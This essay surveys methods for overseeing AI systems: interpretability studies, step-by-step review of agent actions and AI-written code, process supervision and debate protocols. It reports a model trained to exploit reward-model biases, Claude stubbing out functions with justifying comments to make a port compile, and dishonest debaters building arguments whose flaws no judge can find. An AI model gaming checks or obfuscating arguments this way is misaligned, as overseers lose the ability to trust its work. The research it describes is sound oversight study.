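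In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a goal that affected many different answers from a model. Other researchers had trained the model to get high scores from a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, by exploiting its known biases. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but when the same 100 questions were presented outside a conversation, it was active for only one. Suppressing the group of features for the goal cut the chance of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

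Someone who knows about the goal can predict oddities in answers she hasn't seen, which she couldn't do from any single graph. However, the goal explained less of the model's habit of recommending chocolate in recipes. Training had apparently also built a direct link from recipes to chocolate, which produced most of the effect. The researchers also knew about the goal before they started looking.

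### Addition on a circle

Researchers have sometimes recovered a network's entire method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer network that adds numbers modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

The network learned to do this from examples alone. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with their answers, and at first it memorised them. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer the other pairs correctly too.

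The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. It then adds the angles for a and b, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

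This equals 1, the highest possible value, when c is the right answer.

One circle would barely separate the right answer from the closest wrong ones. For any single k, the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, so a small error could make a wrong answer score highest. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle usually scores poorly on another. If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

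The researchers tested this by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five values clearly increased the network's error, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas of the expected kind raised the error by only 3% and did not change the network's proportion of correct answers.

By tracking the five values from their explanation during training, they also discovered that the method had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network still did poorly on new pairs. A reader can also use the explanation to predict, for example, that a network adding modulo 114 could not distinguish 1 from 4 if it relied only on k = 38. Because 3 × 38 = 114, both numbers would land on the same point of the circle.

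Several things made this success possible. The network had one layer and one task, and the researchers could check it on every input. They noticed that the numbers inside it rose and fell in regular waves, which suggested sines and cosines, and they could then use known trigonometric identities. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and they expected larger models to need automated methods.

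Other networks may solve the same problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit, and that a simpler type of network uses many more circles, about one for every two numbers. But once people know a method, they can look for it in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a network that reads the numbers from images and produces an image of the answer.

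### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for a plan in a much larger network, the one used by the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines this network with a separate search program, but they studied the network alone. It suggests a move after a single pass through its 15 layers and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

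They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should have some information about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

Leela keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, which makes this easier to test. The researchers made a small change to the position that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed position, and copied one square's numbers from that run into the run on the original position. In the tenth layer, copying the numbers for the square of White's second move had an average effect across the puzzles that would cut a 50% preference for the right first move to 13%. Copying the numbers for the most important square unrelated to the plan or the change would, on average, cut it only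 to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the twelfth layer that often moves information from the later square back to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number there to zero cut a 50% preference to about 18% or less. A simple program could read White's second move from the network's numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of program on a network with random settings.

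So the researchers had found where the network represents a later move and one route by which that move affects the first, but not the exact procedure. They didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, and they left open what it does in ordinary positions. Their results show part of the chosen line, but not why the network chose it over the others. Schut and colleagues, in their work on teaching AlphaZero's ideas, did use the rejected lines to identify what was distinctive about the chosen one.

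Knowing that a network looks ahead isn't enough to predict its moves, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later study of the same network, argues that the network's learned preferences for certain moves, called priors, override its look-ahead. If so, a researcher could find the winning continuation inside the network and still be wrong to predict that the network will play the first move of that continuation.

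### Access to every part

The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording argued in 2017 that complete access to a system's parts may not be enough to understand it. They applied common neuroscience methods to a microprocessor, which engineers already understood, and the methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip was organised.

Suppose someone removes one transistor from a chip and a racing game stops working, while a card game still runs. She might call it the racing transistor even if it belongs to a circuit for adding numbers, which the racing game uses to move its cars. Her observation would be correct and repeatable, but the label would mislead her about whether a spreadsheet needs that transistor too.

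If she suspects that the chip contains an adder, she can do much better by feeding in pairs of numbers, looking for their sums, and predicting which sums will go wrong when she removes the transistor. Nanda and colleagues did something similar after the waves led them to suspect trigonometry. Better methods also help. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, and the experiments on rhymes tested a specific prediction by changing the model's numbers.

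Lindsey and colleagues reply that making the guess is often the hardest part, and that their method helps because it doesn't require one in advance. They had guessed wrong about the rhymes and discovered their mistake from the graph. When the method works, a trained person can often see the main outline of a graph within an hour or two, although the tests can take longer.

People still have to name the features, though, and they can only use ideas they already have. Nanda and colleagues recognised the trigonometry because they knew it, and Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves because human players and hand-built chess programs look ahead. If a model's strategy were based on an idea that nobody has had yet, a researcher might find the patterns it leaves in the model's numbers and confirm that changing them changes the answer, but still not understand why the strategy works.

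When nobody has found a dangerous plan in a model, an overseer should also be careful about concluding that it has none. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model is safe, because there is a significant chance that they had missed one.

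## Can reviewers oversee long agent runs and AI-written code step by step?

Overseers usually see a queue of proposed actions or program changes, each with a reason, and approve or reject them one at a time. Few will ever look at a model's features.

### Three hundred small changes

Suppose a group of clinics asks an AI agent to shorten its waiting lists. The agent can move patients' appointments and doctors' shifts, but a manager has to approve each change. The agent proposes 300 changes. For each one, the manager's screen shows the old time, the new time and a reason, such as "Dr Osei moves from Hill Street to Harbour on Friday afternoon, because Harbour has twice as many patients waiting." She spends 30 seconds on each change, finds nothing wrong, and finishes after two and a half hours.

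Hill Street had four doctors one Friday afternoon. Four of the changes, scattered through the list, each moved one of them out, so it now has no doctors that afternoon.

The four changes caused the problem only in combination, because the clinic could have managed with any three of them. To find the problem by comparing changes, the manager would have to check groups of four, and 300 changes make about 331 million such groups. At 30 seconds a group, this would take her more than 300 years. She could instead look through the finished rota for every clinic in a few minutes.

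Step-by-step approval would have caught this problem if the screen had also shown how many doctors would remain at Hill Street. At the last of the four changes, that number would have been zero, and she would have stopped. The clinics should add that number, but somebody has to think of it before the review begins, and it only covers one problem. The same 300 changes might also schedule every patient who needs an interpreter on the interpreter's day off. Knowing the plan would have helped her more. If the agent had begun its report by explaining that it was moving doctors from quiet clinics to busy ones, she might well have asked how quiet a clinic was allowed to become.

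OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that checking individual actions was no longer enough for a model that works alone for long periods, so the company added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.

### Showing people the moments that matter

A manager who can't study 300 changes might study ten well-chosen ones. Researchers have developed similar selections for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to earn the most reward. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018, searches recordings of an agent for important moments and shows a short clip of each. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) explains that, roughly, a moment is important if the agent's choice had a big effect on the outcome.

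Suppose a delivery robot estimates that it will earn 50 points on a trip. Choosing the worst direction would reduce that by one point in an empty corridor, but by all 50 at the top of a staircase. A summary with room for one clip would show the staircase. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, chooses more varied clips, so the summary needn't be all staircases, even in a building with many of them.

These summaries seem to help. *I Don't Think So* (2021) cites Amir and Amir's work and a later study by Huber and colleagues as evidence that HIGHLIGHTS helps people understand what agents can do and form mental models of their behaviour. But it also points out that two agents that differ greatly in overall ability could have similar summaries if they act alike at the most important moments. The paper therefore proposes summarising the situations where two agents disagree. Schut and colleagues used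 a similar idea when they looked for new chess concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

HIGHLIGHTS would probably not have helped the clinic manager, because it measures importance by the agent's own estimates of future reward. If the agent's goal included waiting times but not cover, the algorithm would rate moving the last doctor out of Hill Street as no more important than moving the first. If the goal did include cover, the agent would probably not have made the fourth move. A summary built from an agent's own values is therefore likely to omit anything its goal doesn't include.

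Milestones might serve the manager better. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati that summarises an agent's behaviour as a set of "landmarks", or subgoals it tries to reach. A person can inspect what the agent has done at each one. If one landmark were a complete rota for every clinic, the manager would have a reason to open the rota and could see the empty Friday afternoon herself.

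### Reviewing the plan first

The agent could also present its plan before acting. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulation. A language model wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could only watch. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

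The researchers also scored each plan from 1 to 5. These are the results for the 63 people who could only watch:

| Task | Score of the plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

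On average, 86% of them trusted the three flawed plans and 87% trusted the three good ones, so their trust was almost unrelated to the quality of a plan. A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either, as the trip to Japan shows.

The currency plan failed because it put the two transactions the user wanted into one step. The agent performs only one action per step, so it left one out. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the error is easy to miss because both transactions appear in the plan. To judge a plan, people need to know how the agent will carry it out as well as what the plan is meant to do.

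Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. Editing improved the currency plan a little, and the share of correct results rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people who could edit made the good plans worse on average, and in the alarm task they got fewer correct results than people who left the plan alone. Editing and correcting also made the work more mentally demanding.

Approving individual actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the agent then often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could correct its actions, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%. So checking steps can work when the error is in one step and the reviewer can compare that step with what she asked for.

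The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which newer models surpassed long ago, so the percentages don't show how often current agents fail. The plans were also much shorter than the manager's 300 changes. But if people can't tell a good plan from a bad one when it has a handful of actions, showing them a longer plan is unlikely to be enough for them to judge it.

### What a program's text leaves out

Programmers have worked with this problem for decades, because they often have to change code that somebody else wrote. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, not the program's text. Someone who has the theory can navigate the program, in the sense that she can explain how each part relates to the world outside, justify why it is the way it is, and respond well when people want the program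 to do something new.

Suppose the clinics want their booking program to offer video appointments. A newcomer might add a special case in each of the 14 places where the program looks up a room. A programmer with the theory knows that the program treats anything with opening hours and a limit on simultaneous appointments as a clinic, so she adds one more clinic and calls it "Video". Both versions work, but the newcomer's will make the next change harder.

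Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full annotated code, long discussions of the design, and access to the first group. It still proposed several major additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simpler solutions. Later programmers worked on the compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but patches had made it useless.

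Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documents alone. He considered a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs, and he advised new programmers to start afresh.

This is a strong conclusion to draw from two cases that Naur had seen or heard about from people involved. Physicists worked out why the L-shaped gravitational-wave detectors perform so well, although no designer had a theory to pass on. Naur also softens his claim by allowing that a revived theory might differ from the original. A different theory could be good enough, because someone who wants to add video appointments needs one that fits the program and helps her change it.

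If an AI system writes a program and nobody studies it, the program is dead in Naur's sense from its first day. Naur wrote that the death becomes visible when people ask for changes and nobody can respond intelligently, but an AI system may respond quickly and well, so the owners might not notice. They will still need the theory to judge whether the system's change is the equivalent of 14 special cases or of one new clinic.

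### More code than people can read

A company that doubled its programmers' output shows how quickly unread code can accumulate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. (This is Hao He; Gaole He led the study of plans.) In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main program.

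By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that AI reviewers covered rose from 19% to 84%.

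Because the total more than tripled, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after, while the number she approved without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed capacity for careful reading, so the extra pull requests are approved quickly or left to machines.

The company doesn't seem to have suffered for this so far. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they weren't especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. Hao He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss some defects and reveal little about how easy the code will be to maintain. The measures are an even weaker test of Naur's thesis, because a badly placed patch can work perfectly at first, and the compiler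 he described took years to decay.

One result fits his view better. Developers who started using AI produced about 44% more pull requests in codebases created since 2022, but only about 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. Perhaps older code depends more on knowledge that isn't written in it. But the newer codebases also use more modern technology, so the researchers can't separate the two explanations.

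Open-source projects show a similar pattern, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without visible AI use received formal human review, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower when AI use was visible. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

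Naur would probably worry more about who makes the changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that about two thirds of the pull requests that people wrote with AI came from contributors with no ownership of the code, and that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Projects approved AI-assisted pull requests from contributors with little ownership faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members, which was the reverse of the pattern without AI. So the contributors least likely to have a program's theory got less help from the people who had it.

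### Learning less while producing more

Reviewers may also fail to develop the skill that careful review requires. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a randomised trial with about a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. Students who could use GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the control group on practice problems, but 17% lower in a later exam without it. In another trial, with 968 people, participants practised empathic communication themselves while an AI system assessed and guided them, and they improved a great deal. One plausible explanation, according to the review, is that people learn from the part of the work they do themselves. The trials don't directly establish this, because they didn't fully record what participants were doing with the AI.

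Evidence closer to programming is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. A more AI-like style of practice was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among members of teams for two major contests that ban AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because those who found the puzzles hard asked more often.

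If the effect is real, companies could miss it for some time. Like the students' practice scores, the results they see would come from work done with help, and they would find out how well reviewers do without it only when someone had to judge a difficult change alone, as the students had to do in the exam.

### A million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun looks like the best counterexample to Naur, since one engineer replaced an entire program without reading all of the new version. Bun is a popular set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and after 11 days he merged a change that added just over a million lines. Reading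 them at one line a minute, 40 hours a week, would have taken him about eight years.

Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he is an interested party. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed one part of Sumner's account when he found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which indicates that the new version is in everyday use.

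Sumner relied on several safeguards instead of reading every line. Bun's existing tests made more than a million individual checks on one platform, and they could run unchanged on the Rust version because they were written in TypeScript. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and tried the resulting guide on three files before using it on all 1,448. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner monitored their output and read a lot of the old and new code side by side. When he found a mistake, he usually corrected the process so that it wouldn't recur in other files.

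At one point Sumner asked for code that would compile, and Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify these workarounds. He told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Here the step explanations were useful mainly as a warning, because the longest ones came with the worst steps.

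The port introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, a line that checked a value also added a file to a list. Zig runs such a check in every version of a program, but Rust leaves its equivalent out of the version that users receive, so that version never added the file. The translation looks faithful, so someone comparing the two lines would find the error only if she knew that the program needed the check to add the file.

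The port is therefore a weaker counterexample than it seems. Sumner had written the first version of Bun, and he told Claude to keep its structure, so anyone who understood the Zig code would understand the Rust code too. His team already had the theory and could apply it to the port. An engineer who didn't know Bun could have run the same tests, but would have been much less able to write the guide or recognise a bad workaround.

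Sumner plans for the team to gradually rewrite the code in a more natural Rust style. This will be a harder test, because each change will make the code less like the old version. If Claude makes most of those changes too, the team will have to learn the reasons for the new structure from code it didn't write, which the second group in Naur's compiler case failed to do.

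## Can many small checks add up to a sound judgement of the whole?

The clinic manager spent two and a half hours checking 300 changes and missed that Hill Street had no doctor on Friday afternoon. A different set of small questions would have exposed the gap. If there are 12 clinics, each open ten half-days a week, she could ask whether each clinic has a doctor for each half-day. At five seconds each, these 120 questions would take ten minutes, and anyone who can read a rota could answer them.

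Several proposals for overseeing AI systems depend on the hope that a person can generally judge work beyond her ability once someone has divided it into pieces she can judge. The AI researcher Sam Bowman describes this hope in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Whenever people rely on a system's answer, he wants the process to end with a human fully understanding why the answer is correct.

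### Dividing the question

Factored cognition means answering a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones that separate helpers can answer without seeing the whole. Someone choosing a holiday destination could ask one helper to compare fares, another to look up the weather in May and a third to read hotel reviews, and then combine their answers. A helper with a large task can divide it again.

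Beth Barnes explained on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, how a developer could train AI systems this way, using a method called amplification. A first model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. A second learns to imitate the same person answering larger questions with the first model's help, and so on. If every question splits into five and this repeats for six levels, the last model stands in for 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 small answers.

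The difficulty is choosing the questions. "Is this change sensible?" and "Does this clinic have a doctor?" are equally easy to answer, but only the second reveals the problem at Hill Street. Anyone who thinks to ask it already knows something about what a good rota has to achieve. If the AI system chooses the questions, the person answering them has to trust that the system left nothing out.

There may also be too many pieces. The chess proof described earlier divides neatly into small questions, but there are three million of them.

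### How small errors add up

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and each independently has a 0.99 probability of being right. The probability that all of them are right is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. For that probability to reach 0.95, each step's chance of being wrong could be no more than about 1 in 1,950.

The reviewer's mistakes add up too. If she objects to 1% of good steps, she will find fault with 63% of flawless 100-step arguments.

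Errors are often correlated. A writer who misunderstands a definition may get ten steps wrong at once. For the same overall error rate, this correlation leaves more arguments with no errors and makes the faulty ones easier to catch.

Clusters matter even more to a reviewer who can check only a sample. If one of 1,000 steps is flawed and she checks 50 at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. She would have to check 950 steps to raise this to 95%. But if ten steps are flawed, she has about a 40% chance of finding at least one with 50 checks, and if a hundred are flawed, the chance is over 99%. Sampling therefore works well for arguments that fail only when many steps are wrong, but a small sample will probably miss a single error that ruins the whole argument.

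This arithmetic doesn't matter when a machine reliably checks every step, as Lean's kernel does. But the machine can't confirm that someone proved the right theorem or pursued the right goal.

### Feedback on every step

Developers also use small checks to train models. In process supervision, the model gets feedback on each step, whereas in outcome supervision it gets feedback only on the final answer.

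Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared outcome supervision with process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). One of their problems asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. Suppose a model fails to double the 7, writes 5x = 6x − 7 and answers 7. Under outcome supervision, the feedback shows only that 7 is wrong. Under process supervision, a person approves the earlier steps and rejects this one, so the feedback also shows where the error is.

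People labelled about 800,000 steps in this way. The researchers used the labels to train a reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.99 each scores 0.90. If the model gives one of the steps 0.3 instead, the score drops to 0.27.

For each problem, another model generated many solutions and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Its pick had the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from newer exams, it was right on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but process supervision also did better in smaller experiments where both kinds were trained on the same solutions.

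Labellers could also mark a step as neutral, for example if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion. Calling a step a poor suggestion is a judgement about the plan, which validity alone doesn't capture. In testing, though, the researchers had to count each neutral step as either good or bad, so the score lost this distinction.

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how later projects replaced them by rerunning the model from each step, as in the bakery example, and counting how often it reached the right answer. A step gets a good label if solutions continued from it usually succeed. These labels are useful for training, but a false step can also get a good label, because the model can recover from it and no person has judged whether the step was valid.

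### An opponent who points to the flaw

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second AI system looks for flaws in the first one's work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing the calculation. The opponent objects to one step, a call to a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version and decide which model is right without understanding the rest of the change.

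An opponent who knows where the flaw is makes checking far more efficient. Suppose a calculation has 1,048,576 steps and one is wrong. The opponent says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 choices, only one step is left for a person to check. Checking 20 steps at random would give that person about a 1 in 52,000 chance of finding the error.

An opponent can also object to how the claims fit together. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes tests with human debaters and judges in which some debaters misled the judge with claims that were each correct but together suggested something false. The researchers changed the rules so that an opponent could also dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Under this rule, an opponent could tell the clinic manager that Hill Street had no doctor on Friday afternoon, and she could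 confirm it in seconds.

### Flaws that nobody can find

All of this assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano discovered that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument whose flaw nobody can find, including the debater who made it. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their illustration uses the fact that a person can know that a number isn't prime without knowing its factors. For every odd prime p, dividing 2<sup>p−1</sup> by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>8050</sup> by 8,051 leaves 2,274, so 8,051 isn't prime. It must therefore have a factor between 2 and 89, because 90 × 90 is more than 8,051.

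Suppose a dishonest debater insists that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. His opponent knows that one of these claims is false. With a number this small, she can try the possibilities and find that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Barnes and Christiano's number has 617 digits, and cryptographers chose it because it is so hard to factor. The opponent has to guess which half of the range contains a factor, then which half of that half, and so on about a thousand times. The debate almost certainly ends with the dishonest debater claiming that one particular number isn't a factor, and he wins because that claim is true.

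The researchers didn't expect this example to fool a careful judge, who could learn to distrust that kind of argument. They worried more about their debates on physics problems, such as one about an iceberg. In those debates, a debater could defend a false answer with a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. He could then support that claim with another of the same kind. After ten such claims, some would very likely be false, and he could use those to support almost anything. But he wouldn't know which ones were false, so questioning him wouldn't reveal them.

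Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. One of the honest physics arguments already had around 30 claims when the debaters had expanded less than half of it. The biggest disagreement over a claim at the end of a branch was whether its probability of being true was about 100% or 96%. If 30 independent claims each have a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all 30 are true is about 97%. At 96% each, that chance is about 29%. A judge who can't tell 96% from 99.9% therefore can't tell whether to believe the argument.

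Simple debate fails because the judge has no good rule for the case where one debater insists that a long argument contains a flaw but can't point to it. If she sides with the argument, dishonest debaters can win by making arguments whose flaws nobody can find. If she sides with the objection, they can defeat any long honest argument by claiming that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

The debaters could instead write out every step in terms a person can check, and another model could read them all. This works if the full argument is short enough. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when an AI system's own calculation is short, the version a person could judge may be far too long for the system to produce.

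### Estimating instead of finding

In the protocol Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for this problem, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be true. Alice divides her answer into smaller claims, and Bob says how likely each of those is. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim.

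Alice earns points in each round if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named, and she earns more for a bigger error. Nobody knows the true answer until the last round, so until then the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its parts.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. In ordinary debate, Bob has to guess which one it is. Here he can say that one of the ten is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she again hides a flaw among ten parts, he is off by about 0.01. She gains almost nothing, because to gain more she would have to know more than Bob does about where the flaw is.

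The protocol needs a correct argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has a 5% chance of being wrong, Alice's claim has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together.

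If Alice is honest, can answer every question her division raises, and has a stable argument, the theorem guarantees that her average payoff is at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> whatever Bob does, where d is the number of times she divides a claim. If she is dishonest, some strategy for Bob limits her average payoff to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This is true even when her arguments are unstable and nobody can find their flaws. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice as long as each claim has few parts, since the computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of parts.

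Honesty is therefore Alice's best strategy, but the difference in reward may be hard to detect. If ρ is 4 and Alice divides her claims five times, the reward for honest answers is 1/4<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.00024, while the reward from the last round alone can be as high as 1. A developer would need a very large number of debates to tell an Alice who is always right from one who is right 80% of the time.

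The stability condition also excludes many arguments. If an argument has 100 steps and needs all of them, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step could then make the conclusion certain to fail, if exactly one step is always wrong, whereas the 63% calculated earlier assumed independent errors. Most mathematical proofs need every step, and so do some plans, such as moving a company's backups before deleting the originals. If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and think people should in any case be suspicious of conclusions that depend delicately on many rough human judgements.

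Their own work shows how easily a flaw can go unnoticed. The main theorem in an early version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the researchers later found and corrected the mistake.

### How far the idea can go

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems and is easier to follow. Alice says which of her smaller claims are true. Bob then either picks one of the claims to examine further or shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses.

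Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support her, and lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support her, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance if he checks ten. But if Alice lists only 50 papers, one false claim is enough to make her wrong about the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it with a single check may be just 1 in 50, so he can object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

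With this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this is guaranteed for each question, not just on average. The researchers also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking people questions but assuming nothing about how they reach their answers.

This limit is severe for step-by-step reasoning. If a proof has 1,024 steps, all of them necessary, and Alice keeps dividing it in half, each division has a ρ of 2 and it takes ten divisions to reach a single step. If nobody knows where a flaw might be, Bob has to repeat the debate roughly 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times to have a good chance of finding it, which is no less work than checking every step.

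### Experiments with model judges

If every step needs checking, an AI system can do the reading. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested this on 21 AI-written proofs of research problems, 11 of them valid according to experts. Sun's agent rewrites each step in more detail and has to find support for every outside theorem it uses. It accepts a proof only if it can verify all the steps. These are the averages over three trials:

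| Method | Invalid proofs rejected, out of 10 | Valid proofs accepted, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 7.67 | 8.33 |
| A model checks one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent | 10 | 8 |

The agent's three wrong rejections show how strict checking can penalise good work. Two of them were on one problem, where the agent pointed out that certain numbers might be zero, which would make dividing by them invalid. Experts in the field take it for granted that these numbers aren't zero.

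Reading sentence by sentence did as well overall, so the benefit of the more elaborate method is uncertain. Ten correct rejections are weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that accepted a quarter of all invalid proofs would still reject ten in a row about 6% of the time. The problems were also public, so the models may have seen discussions of them. Sun found that another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified all 21 correctly when simply asked to find flaws.

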